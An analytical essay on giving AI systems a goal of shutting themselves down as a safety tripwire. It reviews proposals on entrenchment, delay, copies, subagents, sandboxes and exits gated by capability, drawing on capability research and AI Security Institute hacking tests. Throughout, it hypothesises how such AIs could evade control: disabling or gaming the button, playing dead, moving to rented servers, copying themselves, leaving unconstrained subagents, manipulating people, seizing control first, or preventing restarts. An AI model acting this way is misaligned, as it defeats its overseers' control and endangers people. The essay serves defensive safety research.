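Goldstein and Robinson call it entrenchment when an AI pursues a harmless goal to extremes. Their example is an AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it makes more. After a million paperclips it is 99.999 per cent confident that it has reached its goal, but it still has a reason to keep checking and producing, until it is competing with people for resources. Aiming for *exactly* a thousand doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can keep recounting them. A deadline may help, but not if the AI is unsure what time it is.

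They derive entrenchment from three assumptions: the AI maximises the expected value of its goal, never gives a possible event a probability of exactly 0, and cares about nothing except reaching the goal. AIXI meets the second assumption. The programs it considers always include some in which it survives whatever it is about to do, so it never regards any exit as completely certain. Theorem 8 therefore does not settle what AIXI would do with negative rewards, because the theorem is about certain death and an agent that knows its environment.

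Goldstein and Robinson think that a shutdown-seeking AI is unlikely to entrench, because the goal of shutting down differs from the goal of making paperclips in two ways. First, an AI that has shut down can do nothing afterwards, so it cannot keep working to make sure that it succeeded. Second, perhaps no AI can falsely believe that it has ceased to exist, though one can falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips. They appeal to Descartes, who argued that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. This second difference depends on defining shutdown so that an AI that has shut down no longer exists.

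Both asymmetries concern what happens after an attempt. They remove the endless recounting, which is a real advantage over most goals. But as Goldstein and Robinson say, any entrenchment would now have to come before a successful attempt. Descartes's argument doesn't help there, because an AI that is still thinking knows that it hasn't shut down yet, but not whether the button will work when it presses it. If anything, an AI that can never check its success afterwards has more reason to check everything beforehand. The preparations that worry Conitzer, including backups in case the shutdown plan fails, all happen before the attempt.

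### How long it would wait

The attraction of waiting is easiest to calculate for an AI that gets only one attempt. Let p₀ be the AI's estimate of the chance that an attempt made now will succeed, and p₁ its estimate after k steps of preparation. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of shutting down by γ, a discount factor slightly below 1. An attempt now is worth p₀, and a prepared attempt is worth γᵏ × p₁. The AI should therefore act now if

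p₀ > γᵏ × p₁.

Suppose the AI thinks a button will work with probability 0.99, preparation would raise this to 0.999, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. If the preparation takes nine steps, pressing the button afterwards is worth 0.99004, slightly more than the 0.99 from pressing it now, so the AI prepares first. If it takes ten steps, waiting is worth only 0.98905, so the AI presses the button now.

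The same rule holds for an agent that receives negative rewards and would have to live forever if its attempt failed. Raising the penalty for each step from 0.1 to 10 would not make this agent act sooner, because it makes a failed attempt worse in the same proportion as it makes waiting worse. The choice depends instead on how long the agent would have to live after a failure. For an agent that does not discount future rewards but has exactly 1,000 steps left to live, the answer is the same as in the example, where preparation is worthwhile if it takes nine steps but not if it takes ten.

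Even if preparation made success certain, the AI would delay for only a limited time. At a discount factor of 0.999, an AI that thinks the button has a 50 per cent chance of working would spend up to 692 steps on such preparation. At 90 per cent the limit is 105 steps, and at 99 per cent it is ten. Once p₀ is higher than the discount factor, no preparation is worth even one step. This supports Conitzer's advice to make the button extremely simple, fast and reliable, and to make the outer sandbox as slow and difficult to leave as possible. But p₀ is the AI's own estimate, so a perfect button won't help if the AI suspects a trick. And a few steps may be enough time to do harm if the AI writes and runs a whole program in each one.

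Without discounting, γ is 1, and any improvement in the odds justifies any finite delay. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent can collect a reward once, by taking a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. It would receive 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. If we replace the reward with the chance of a successful shutdown, the AI prepares for ever. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would stop preparing and act at step 32, with a 97 per cent chance of success.

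To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require goals to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can barely affect how well the agent has done. The goal of shutting down eventually is not continuous, because an agent still running after a million steps could still achieve it completely. A goal of shutting down soon, where every step of delay reduces the value, is continuous. Conitzer also wants the AI to aim to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and suggests borrowing from research on AI systems that try to change the world as little as possible.

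Too much impatience creates other problems. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shutdown promised after a hundred steps of work is worth only about 0.00003 as much as an immediate one, so the AI has almost no reason to do the work. A very impatient AI might also choose the quickest way to shut down when a slower one would do less damage.

Letting the AI try as often as it likes may be a better protection. If a failed attempt takes one step and leaves later chances unchanged, the AI in the example can press the button now and begin its nine steps of preparation only if nothing happens. This plan is worth about 0.9999, compared with 0.9900 for preparing first. Even without discounting, trying first is better as long as preparation would leave some chance of failure, because the early attempt gives the AI an extra chance to succeed. However, the AI has to believe that it will get further attempts.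 If it expects its developers to respond to a failed attempt by preventing it from shutting down, it again has only one attempt.

An AI that wants to shut down might consider disempowering humanity first, in case a failed shutdown attempt led people to stop it from ever trying again. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a reasonable attempt to shut down without a takeover would be more reliable, because people might block a takeover. They add, crediting a reviewer, that people who noticed an attempted takeover could always choose to let the AI shut down.

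The first reply is convincing for a weak AI with a good button. With p₀ at 0.99, a takeover would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to be the better option, even if shutdown afterwards were certain. The reply is less convincing for a very capable AI that distrusts the button. If that AI thinks the button has a 50 per cent chance of working and a takeover has an 80 per cent chance, the takeover looks better unless it takes very long. The second reply also weakens the first. The AI was supposed to avoid a takeover because people might frustrate its goal, but if they respond by shutting it down, a failed takeover achieves that goal. The two replies are consistent only if people would have shut the AI down without the takeover, in which case it could have asked them to. An AI that wants never to be switched on again also has a further motive to deal with people before shutting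 down, which this calculation leaves out.

Some reasons for delay have nothing to do with the odds of success. Conitzer imagines an AI whose earlier training or higher-level instructions tell it to complete every objective it receives. If its developers told it to shut down quickly and, failing that, to do some other job, it might put off the shutdown until it had done the job as well as possible, possibly making major changes in the world along the way. It would wait even if the developers had made the shutdown button perfectly reliable and clearly asked for speed.

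Conitzer also describes a case that he concedes may seem fanciful. An AI about to press its button might reflect that other AIs are probably in the same position. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, even if the action doesn't cause that outcome. If similar AIs reason alike, one AI's decision to help the others shut down is good evidence that they will help it too, so it may go out into the world to help them before it shuts itself down. An AI that follows causal decision theory would not have this reason to wait, because it considers only what its action causes. Conitzer thinks that rewording the goal might remove the problem, for example by specifying that the AI should shut itself down "without outside help from other AIs".

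## What counts as shutting down

An instruction to shut down doesn't specify what has to stop or for how long. *Self-shutdown AI*, a forum post based on an entry to an AI alignment contest, proposes giving an agent this goal in plain English. A footnote lists things the goal could mean, such as cutting off the building's electricity, stopping the container (the sealed software environment in which a program runs) or turning off one particular computer. The post doesn't settle which is meant, but says the choice might matter a great deal to anyone who tried the scheme. It would matter because a capable AI may bring about any outcome that fits the wording, even one its developers didn't intend.

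### Pressing the button

The simplest choice is an AI that wants to press a button. Goldstein and Robinson's training method, which rewards the AI for each press, could easily produce one. They acknowledge that the AI may come to care about the button and not about the shutdown that follows, which would give it a reason to disable the button so that it could press it and keep running. Conitzer adds that such an AI might then acquire resources to make sure that it had really pressed the button, or press it many times. By that point it would have left the inner sandbox and disabled its off-switch.

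Training could also teach an AI to value being close to shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that confuse a goal with the steps towards it. Methods that learn a reward from people's choices are prone to this, because people choose many things for what they lead to. An AI trained to shut down may also receive some reward for steps towards shutdown, which it can collect only while it is running. Suppose shutting down is worth 100 points and standing beside the shutdown button is worth 1 point per time step. With a discount factor of 0.999, standing there forever is worth 1,000 points, so the AI never presses the button.

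In that paper, the shutdown case is a thought experiment, and the main theorem covers an environment with only three states. But Marklund and colleagues describe a real agent that behaved this way in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ended the game. It had learned a reward for being near the goal, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding only the press itself, but they often reward progress too because it speeds up learning.

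If the goal is to shut down by any means, the AI gains nothing by disabling the button, but it may choose a harmful means. Conitzer therefore makes the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". Pressing a disabled button doesn't achieve this, and neither does shutting down by means of an explosion.

Taken literally, the combined goal means that the AI fails if the developers cut its power before it can press the button. As in Russell's coffee example, the AI therefore has a reason to keep itself running until it can shut itself down in the approved way. Elsewhere, Conitzer suggests a milder wording, in which leaving the inner sandbox and pressing the button is only the *preferred* way to shut down. If a shutdown by the developers ranked equally high, the AI would have no reason to resist them, though it might try to provoke them into shutting it down.

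### Compute, deadlines and playing dead

Goldstein and Robinson also offer a definition that doesn't depend on a button, in which an AI shuts down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. They note that there are many other reasons to let advanced AIs monitor their own computing resources. But an AI could satisfy this definition by moving its work to rented servers and leaving its original machine idle. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft pointed out that an AI able to rewrite its own code could also replace itself with a program that does nothing. That would be harmless, whereas the move to rented servers might be a disaster, but the original machine would use almost no computing power in either case.

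The threshold also has to be lower than the computing power an AI keeps during a "slow shutdown". Goldstein and Robinson suggest this punishment to discourage an AI from misbehaving in order to get switched off. Developers would reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the shutdown. If the threshold is 5 per cent of normal use and a slow shutdown leaves the AI with 2 per cent, the punishment gives the AI what it wants. Their draft had suggested separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown, so that developers could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. But an AI that wants to avoid a sad shutdown has a reason to resist one of its off-switches.

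Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model an agent as moving between states and define shutdown as entering a "safe" state, which the agent can never leave. Researchers can add any further conditions they like. For example, they could require the agent to shut down within five minutes of being deployed, or to shut down without creating remote subagents, which are further AIs working on its behalf elsewhere. Gunter and colleagues concede that subagents may be hard to quantify in practice.

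Gunter and colleagues use these conditions to judge agents. The conditions would need rewording to serve as an agent's goals, because an agent can lose all chance of meeting them. An AI that has worked for a month can no longer shut down within five minutes of deployment, so it would gain nothing by pressing a button that it has just learned to reach. The five minutes would have to start when the AI becomes able to press the button, and the AI would still need a reason to shut down after they have passed. A goal that gradually loses value with delay would give it that reason. The condition on subagents has the same flaw, unless an AI that has already created a subagent can still meet the condition by deleting it.

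The paper's central question is whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. Agents that come close to maximising their reward will, if the two environments are similar enough and no other state in the new one closely resembles a safe one. For example, if such agents take at most 20 steps on average to shut down in the original environment, they take at most 21 in the new one. Gunter and colleagues show that without the condition on states, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can mean that no near-optimal agent ever truly shuts down. An agent can instead "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but gives it a small chance of leaving at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent stays there for about a thousand steps on average and then carries on.

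Low computing use only resembles shutdown, because it can rise again. People can reverse many other kinds of shutdown too, and an AI may care a great deal whether they do.

### Off for now, off for good, off again and again

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between temporary and permanent shutdown. An AI that seeks temporary shutdown expects to run again. Before shutting down, it might set up cyber defences to prevent people from permanently disabling it while it is off, especially if it has a secondary goal to return to, such as making paperclips. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft noted that an AI that cares about being turned off only once might turn itself back on and "then do whatever". It would already have achieved its main goal, so it would have no reason to shut down again.

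An AI that seeks permanent shutdown has nothing to protect, and Goldstein and Robinson think it may have less reason to prepare in this way. But it has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it. The people most likely to restart it are its developers, who may want to study what happened or run an adjusted version. A comment under *Self-shutdown AI* imagines an AI that also wants to stop anyone from activating modified successors. The commenter compares it to a useless box, a toy that switches itself off, except that the AI also destroys itself and anything that could recreate it.

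An AI may also influence people after it shuts down, through the work it leaves behind. Conitzer considers keeping an AI in a sandbox, sealed off from the world, and looking at its work only once it is off. He warns that the AI might design the work to trick people into turning it back on outside the sandbox. An AI that wanted to stay off could likewise design its work to scare people away from restarting it.

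Goldstein and Robinson say that rewarding every press of a button may also produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, and that such an AI may be particularly likely to entrench. It has to be running again before it can shut down again, so it wants control of the on-switch as well as the off-switch. The commenter on the draft pictured it turning itself off and on forever. Such an AI would resist anything that might break the cycle, including a permanent shutdown, so it would have the self-preservation that the shutdown goal was supposed to remove.

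Goldstein and Robinson suggest negative rewards as a possible fix for an AI that cares only about its button, but these rewards seem to make an agent want permanent shutdown. Martin and colleagues define death as the end of an agent's percepts and count time in the agent's own steps. If people switch their agent off for a year and restart it with its history intact, it receives its next percept as if nothing had happened, so a temporary shutdown is worth nothing to it. As long as it expects people to restart it, it also expects more negative rewards, which gives it a reason to prevent the restart.

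Developers would be better off with an AI that wants its current run to end and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The same commenter thought the proposal made sense only if the AI were indifferent to being turned on again. If the developers restarted it, they would have to make sure the new run also had a shutdown goal, or the AI would have no tripwire.

An AI with any of these goals might do something destructive to get shut down, and the danger is greater if it wants to stay off. Conitzer's example is an AI that blows up the world, and a commenter on the draft imagined one that starts a nuclear war so that nobody is left to repair it or supply it with power. Conitzer's protections against delay (a goal of shutting down quickly and gracefully, an easy button and limits on side effects) apply here too, though he acknowledges that grace and speed are hard to specify precisely to an AI.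 The easy button seems the strongest, since starting a war is a slower and less reliable way to shut down than pressing a button. It offers less protection against an AI that wants never to run again, because if the button leaves the AI's files intact, someone could restart it.

### A process, its weights or every copy

The robot in the locked room has one body, so its button clearly turns off that body. Software can run as many processes at once, all using the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Current tests of whether AIs obey shutdown requests often concern a single process. In *ShutdownMod*, an agent counts as having stopped once it returns the command to terminate, and one of the requests tells it to "terminate this instance immediately". Each of the seven models in the main experiment could take 9,000 of these tests only because stopping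 leaves the weights untouched. Ending a process is a sensible test of obedience, but it wouldn't get rid of a dangerous AI.

In 2023, Gwern pressed this point in the comments under Goldstein and Robinson's draft. Gwern wrote that people discussing such agents tend to picture one persistent program on one computer, and offered AutoGPT as a counterexample. AutoGPT pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a swarm of these calls to shut "itself" off. A single forward pass, the calculation that produces the model's next word or word fragment, ends by itself before its result is used. At times only the surrounding software may be running, and it is unclear whether the AI is off then. If shutdown requires erasing the weights, an AI that runs on another company's servers may be unable to do it. Gwern also asked about altered versions, such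 as a model that someone has compressed, averaged with another or trained a little further, and about new models that an AI trains as part of a coding task.

Goldstein suggested that for "generative agents", which keep a written record of their experiences called a memory stream, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to the record. As for altered versions, he expected any agent with at least human-level general intelligence to have some idea of what counts as itself, and developers could perhaps define shutdown in terms of that idea. He agreed that the language models of the time probably had no such idea.

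Gwern rejected both answers. An agent can act without adding to its memory stream, for instance by writing a script that finds vulnerable computers and uploads the agent to them. If it can't write to the memory file on disk, it can keep the same notes in working memory. Gwern also doubted there is a fact about which versions are the same AI. By a strict mathematical standard, altered models compute different functions, so none of them is the original, and a shutdown-seeking AI would not care if they ran forever. A more practical standard would count a version as part of the AI if leaving it running would be bad for people. But to apply this standard, an AI must already be able to recognise what is bad for people, which is a much harder problem than shutdown.

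Goldstein's second answer also leaves a dangerous amount up to the AI. Goldstein and Robinson warn that it might regard splitting into two AIs as a kind of death, or think that it ceases to exist every time it changes. An AI with the first view could try to achieve its goal by copying itself. A reviewer suggested another view, which they describe as particularly dangerous. An AI that believes it is identical with all its copies, or with all similar versions, might try to destroy the world to make sure that every one of them is off. An AI with too narrow an idea of itself would instead leave copies running.

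The number of copies may be large. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same figure for the "most-used" internal platform. Both reports rely on Anthropic's own count, and the agents may not all have used the same model. If they did, and one of them found an exit that ended only its own process, the other 29,999 would keep running. If all of them gained a dangerous capability and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of shutting down promptly, about 30 would probably fail to do so.

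Developers could avoid part of this problem by making the button do more than the AI's goal requires. The AI's goal could be to end its own process, while the button stops every process that uses the same weights. The AI would then have no reason to look for its copies, and nobody would need to teach it what counts as itself. The developers would have to decide which altered versions of the model to include, but they would know which processes they had started. The button could not stop copies running from stolen weights or copies that an AI had made elsewhere. It would also be disruptive, since one agent pressing it could interrupt 30,000 jobs, and developers would be tempted to limit its effect.

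### Subagents and successors

An AI can also leave behind a different AI. *Self-shutdown AI* describes an AI that doesn't know how to shut down, so it builds a question-answering AI to tell it how. The second AI destroys the world while compiling an exhaustive answer. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, people promise to shut an AI down once it has made enough paperclips, and it builds specialised subagents to help. The subagents could be dangerous if they don't seek shutdown themselves.

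Goldstein and Robinson do not think this is a serious problem. They argue that an AI designing another AI is in much the same position as a human designer. It will worry that the new AI might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so it will want a safe design. They regard a shutdown goal as a way to make an agent safe whatever its task, so we might expect a shutdown-seeking AI to build subagents that seek shutdown too. Goldstein made the same argument to Gwern about successors.

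Gwern replied that an AI whose goal is its own shutdown has no reason to care what another AI does. Another commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft explained how this indifference could go wrong. Suppose an AI has to build an assistant for alignment research before it gets access to its shutdown button. The AI may find it easier to confine the assistant than to give it good goals. Once people have checked that the assistant is useful, they let the AI shut down, and the assistant starts trying to escape.

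Goldstein's argument works for a subagent that could interfere with its maker's shutdown, but the maker needs that subagent to behave only until the shutdown succeeds. Human designers worry about what their creations will do in the long run because they, or people they care about, will live with the results. An AI that wants only to shut down has no stake in what happens afterwards. If its developers have also told it to hurry, it has even less reason to spend time making its subagents safe.

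If developers rewarded the AI only for a shutdown that leaves no subagents behind, as in one of Gunter and colleagues' examples, the AI would have a reason to remove its subagents first. The developers would then have to define "subagent". A script that runs every night might count, and so might instructions that the AI leaves for another agent. If the AI's job is to help build new models, a strict rule would make its goal impossible to achieve.

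### Shutting down other AIs

A shutdown-seeking AI might also go out of its way to shut other AIs down. Conitzer argues that evidential decision theory may recommend this. He thinks his argument also applies to functional decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Copies of a single model fit his description best, because if 30,000 agents run on the same weights, each one's decision is strong evidence of what the others will decide in the same situation.

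Helping other AIs shut down might be welcome if it removed dangerous copies that would otherwise have kept running. But the AI would have to stay on and interfere with systems outside its sandbox, and it might shut down AIs that people depend on.

Conitzer's amended goal excludes help from other AIs, which removes an AI's motive to help others in the hope that they will help it. Taken literally, the amended goal has the same flaw as the goal of pressing a button. If a shutdown by another AI counts as failure, an AI that expects to shut itself down later has a reason to fight off any automated system that its developers use to stop it. If such a shutdown counts as success, the motive to help other AIs returns. To avoid both problems, the AI would have to be exactly indifferent between being shut down by another AI and carrying on. Goldstein and Robinson prefer a plain shutdown goal partly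 because they think an AI with such a precise balance would be considerably harder to build.

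## Giving every dangerous capability a route to shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson design a separate environment for each dangerous ability. The locked room is for an AI that might escape. If developers fear hacking, they can put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who cracks its cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in exchange for work. An AI that can't hack then has a reason to do its job, while one that can hack opens the safe and shuts itself down. If developers fear that the AI will get onto the internet, they can give it the goal of shutting down by a particular protocol and publish that protocol on a website. An AI that gets online finds the instructions and follows them.

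In Goldstein and Robinson's last design, the developers make the AI want to shut down but, instead of using a lock, order it to stay on. It can reach its goal only if it learns to disobey. It's less clear that this measures an ability. A robot that can't pick a lock lacks a skill, but an AI that obeys an order not to press a button may lack only the inclination to press it. If its shutdown goal really overrides everything else, it will disobey right away. If obedience is stronger, shutdown isn't its overriding goal. Goldstein and Robinson add that this AI has an incentive to manipulate people into letting it shut down, for example by persuading them to withdraw the order. The design therefore lets persuasive AIs shut down as well as disobedient ones.

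### Trip problems and nested sandboxes

Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* replaces the lock with a "trip problem" that the AI must solve to shut down. A hard problem from no particular field limits general ability, because an AI becomes more likely to solve it as its overall problem-solving improves. A problem just outside the AI's permitted field can be easy, since it is meant to catch straying early. A problem meant to catch an AI that understands its own situation has to go unnoticed by any AI that doesn't. In a hypothetical case, a translation program might come across a notice in a server log that the program now reading it can end itself by printing a certain word. An AI that sees only text to translate would translate the notice, but one that knows it is a program on that server might print the word. Conitzer's advice to tell the AI about its exits can't apply here,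 because an AI that had been told about the notice could print the word without understanding its own situation.

Conitzer puts several exits into one enclosure. The inner sandbox should be just strong enough that an escape from it would begin to worry the developers. They can't make the outer sandbox perfectly strong, because the AI needs some connection to people to be useful. Even an AI that can send only text messages might persuade somebody to change the computer it runs on.

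One of Conitzer's exits is a website that anybody can reach, and the developers tell the AI its address. A single visit opens the inner sandbox or, more simply, shuts the AI down. The AI only has to visit the site or get a person to visit it, whereas in Goldstein and Robinson's version it has to read a page. Search engines and curious readers would trigger an ordinary public page by accident. The developers could prevent most of these accidents by giving each AI a long random address that nobody else has seen, so that a visit would nearly always mean the address had got out through the AI.

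His other exit is the set of puzzles for detecting manipulation. These test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The developers add further exits for any other abilities they fear.

### An exit for each danger

These designs fail most simply when an AI becomes dangerous at something that no exit requires. Suppose an AI scores 2 in hacking and 8 in persuasion, persuasion is dangerous from 7 upwards, and the only exit requires a 5 in hacking. The AI is already dangerous and can't shut itself down. Further training might raise its persuasion to 10 without bringing it any closer to opening the exit. With a second exit that opens at 5 in persuasion, the AI would have shut itself down before its persuasion became dangerous.

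Separate exits for separate skills still leave gaps, because some harms need a moderate amount of two skills. To steal a company's data, an AI might trick an employee into giving up a password and then use it competently. If scores of 4 in both hacking and persuasion are enough for that, an AI could steal the data without being able to use an exit that requires a 5 in either skill. The developers would have to lower one of the exits below 4 or build another that requires a little of each skill. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, and nobody will build an exit for every pair.

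Developers can provide fewer routes to shutdown if dangerous capabilities reliably emerge together. An AI that is dangerously good at persuasion would then usually also be good enough at hacking to reach a shutdown route that requires hacking. There is a fair amount of recent evidence on whether these capabilities do emerge together.

### How well one ability predicts another

Researchers look for a general factor, a single hidden quantity that would account for models' scores on many different tests. They report how much of the variance it explains, which is roughly how much of the difference between models could be reproduced by giving each model one number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives 79.4 per cent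 for a set of frontier models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 90 per cent for a core set of five benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports the lowest figure, with the first component explaining only about half the variance in a much larger collection of scores with more gaps.

These percentages are less reassuring than they sound, because an exit works only if one particular skill predicts another, which is harder than predicting both from a general score. If a general factor explains 79 per cent of the variance in hacking and in persuasion, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between the two skills is 0.79. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the most persuasive sixth of models are dangerous, and that the only exit requires average hacking skill. About 4 per cent of the dangerous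 models would be unable to open it. If the general factor explains only half the variance in each skill, that share rises to about 20 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how easy the exit is. If the exit requires as much skill in hacking as the danger requires in persuasion, so that only the best sixth of hackers can get out, about 39 per cent of the dangerous persuaders stay in, even with the higher figure. A shared exit therefore has to require much less skill than the danger it guards against.

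Even these estimates may be optimistic. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks spanning many years show higher correlations, because models separated by years differ on almost any task. The correlation is therefore less useful to a developer comparing this month's model with last month's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the first component mostly reflects model size. Knowing that larger models are better at most things doesn't help a developer anticipate what happens when someone trains a model of fixed size to be better at selling.

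How well one capability predicts another also depends on which tests are compared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses six main benchmarks, none of which measures persuasion. Two of them, a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04, but that figure may rest on as few as five models, so it is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent. Across a wider range of tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, against 0.79 within a category. Developers could probably rely on a shutdown route that requires coding skill to catch many AIs that are good at mathematics, but they would be guessing if they relied on it to catch AIs that are good at manipulating people.

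### Puzzles that a persuasive model fails

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about Conitzer's puzzles. It tested OpenAI's o3 on a task in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target knows only part. The persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others, because a target that learns everything will choose a different proposal.

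In the strictest version, the target was a program that ignored rhetoric, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The persuader had to find out what the target knew and valued before deciding what to reveal. Human participants succeeded 29 per cent of the time and o3 6 per cent, no better than the 10 per cent the researchers allowed for chance. When the researchers showed the persuaders this information, o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and the humans 22 per cent.

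They then replaced the program with people who acted on their own opinions. This time o3 persuaded 43 per cent of its targets without seeing their views, and human persuaders 37 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. When the persuaders could see the targets' views, o3 succeeded 94 per cent of the time and the humans 54 per cent. The model asked fewer questions than the humans and stated many more facts, an approach that worked on people although it had failed on the program.

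If developers had used the strict version as a route to shutdown, o3 would almost never have reached it, even though it was at least as persuasive as the people in the experiment. Conitzer requires the puzzles to be easier than effective manipulation, but for o3 the puzzle was harder. An easier option is the classic false-belief test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. Moore and colleagues note that earlier language models could already answer written versions of this test, though small changes to the wording led them to wrong answers. If the route to shutdown had used the classic test, models that gave little reason to worry could have reached shutdown years ago.

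The experiment has clear limits. In the version with real opinions, only 41 of o3's games remained after exclusions. Choosing a policy proposal is also very different from acting against one's own interests. And o3 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better on the strict task. But the problem isn't specific to o3, because a developer who chooses a puzzle on the grounds that *people* need theory of mind to persuade one another is assuming that the AI will persuade in the same way.

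### Manipulation that needs no escape

If a persuasive AI's job is to answer questions, it can use its answers to get people to act for it without leaving the inner sandbox. Conitzer replies that, in that case, the developers have made the inner sandbox too strong. The ability to manipulate people through a permitted channel should worry them, so it should have given the AI an easy way out.

This is a sound rule for designing sandboxes, and it prevents developers from assuming that an AI is harmless because its sandbox is unbroken. It is less useful for detecting that a sandbox is too strong. To detect that, developers must discover that the AI inside can manipulate people, and they built the route to shutdown because they weren't confident they would notice this themselves.

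Conitzer hopes the website may solve the problem without any puzzles, since an AI with a dangerous ability to manipulate people could surely get one of them to visit a web page. This has an advantage over theory-of-mind puzzles because the AI can reach shutdown by persuading someone in whatever way it usually does. The website would probably have worked for o3, which could have tried its usual method of presenting many facts.

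This exit is too easy, because almost any chatbot could use it. People open links all the time, and a polite request would often be enough. Developers could make the exit harder by telling users never to visit the page, so that the AI would have to talk someone into breaking a rule. That is closer to the manipulation developers fear, but it may make the exit too hard to reach. An AI might shift the political opinions of thousands of users, who wouldn't think they were breaking a rule, and still fail to get one forewarned user to open a forbidden link. Conitzer concedes that developers may not get all such judgements exactly right.

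### Easier than the harm, harder than the job

Opening the website has to take more capability than the AI needs to be helpful, but less than it needs to cause serious harm. The same applies to every other exit. If an AI needs a hacking score of 3 to do its job and becomes dangerous at 8, the developers can make the exit require a score of 5. Zhang's first worry about trip problems is that there may be no such gap. Every problem might be either so easy that any useful AI solves it, or so hard that an AI able to solve it can also improve itself rapidly or otherwise get out of control.

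How serious this is depends on the AI's job. An AI that predicts the shapes of proteins needs no hacking skill, so nearly any hacking exit will work. Zhang has such systems in mind when he imagines an AI that solves a problem in nanotechnology much as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, solved protein folding. If that AI unexpectedly began to think strategically about the wider world, the trip problem would catch it. But an AI that looks for security holes in its owner's software needs an attacker's skills to do its work, so no exit can be too hard for it yet easy enough for an attacker.

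General-purpose assistants lie between these cases, and the evidence of a general factor is bad news for them. The more closely abilities rise together, the fewer exits developers need, because one lock will detect many dangerous capabilities. But an AI that is good at its job will then also be good at everything else, including opening the lock. This most affects Zhang's problem just outside the permitted field, which assumes that an AI can be excellent inside the field and poor outside it. Zhang himself suspects that keeping an AI to one field is less practical than his scheme needs.

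Goldstein and Robinson say that doing what people ask should ideally be the easiest way for the AI to get shut down, and that shutting down without doing so should take a large leap in ability. This makes the AI useful. But the more ability it needs to shut down without doing the job, the closer it is to the dangerous capability when it does. If the job takes ability at level 3, shutting down without doing it takes level 7, and the dangerous capability takes level 8, the AI works reliably but its shutdown gives developers very little warning.

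The safe example shows that reaching shutdown can take more skill than doing serious damage. Human attackers seldom break good encryption, because it is easier to steal a password or find a badly configured server. An AI could do a great deal of damage in the same way while still being far from able to crack the codes on its safe. The developers would have to use weak codes on purpose. They would also have to choose a weakness that takes skill to exploit, because an AI with no talent for hacking can try every combination of a short code if it has enough computing power.

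Zhang advises erring on the side of making shutdown too easy to reach. He notes that people can always turn the AI back on, but adds that they should think hard before restarting one that has passed a tripwire. Following this advice causes more false alarms as the number of routes to shutdown grows. If a harmless AI has a 2 per cent chance of being able to use each route, one route is a minor nuisance, but with twenty independent routes the AI has a 33 per cent chance of being able to use at least one. The developers then have to choose between losing a third of their harmless AIs and removing some of the routes.

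Conitzer also prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve right away or never solve, because an AI that takes months to solve one might shut down long after people have come to depend on it. This rules out many realistic hacking tests, which are inherently long.

### A model in between

A well-placed exit can warn developers only if they try a model that can use it but isn't yet dangerous. Conitzer's theorem assumes that they try such a model, but whether they get the chance depends on how gradually capabilities grow.

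Hacking is the capability with the best public record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack called The Last Ones on a company network with four parts and about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

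The following month AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, and two sets of ten with an unchanged model would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the model really improved. AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new release. Developers who rely on gradual growth would therefore have to let each important checkpoint try the exits, not only the version they plan to sell.

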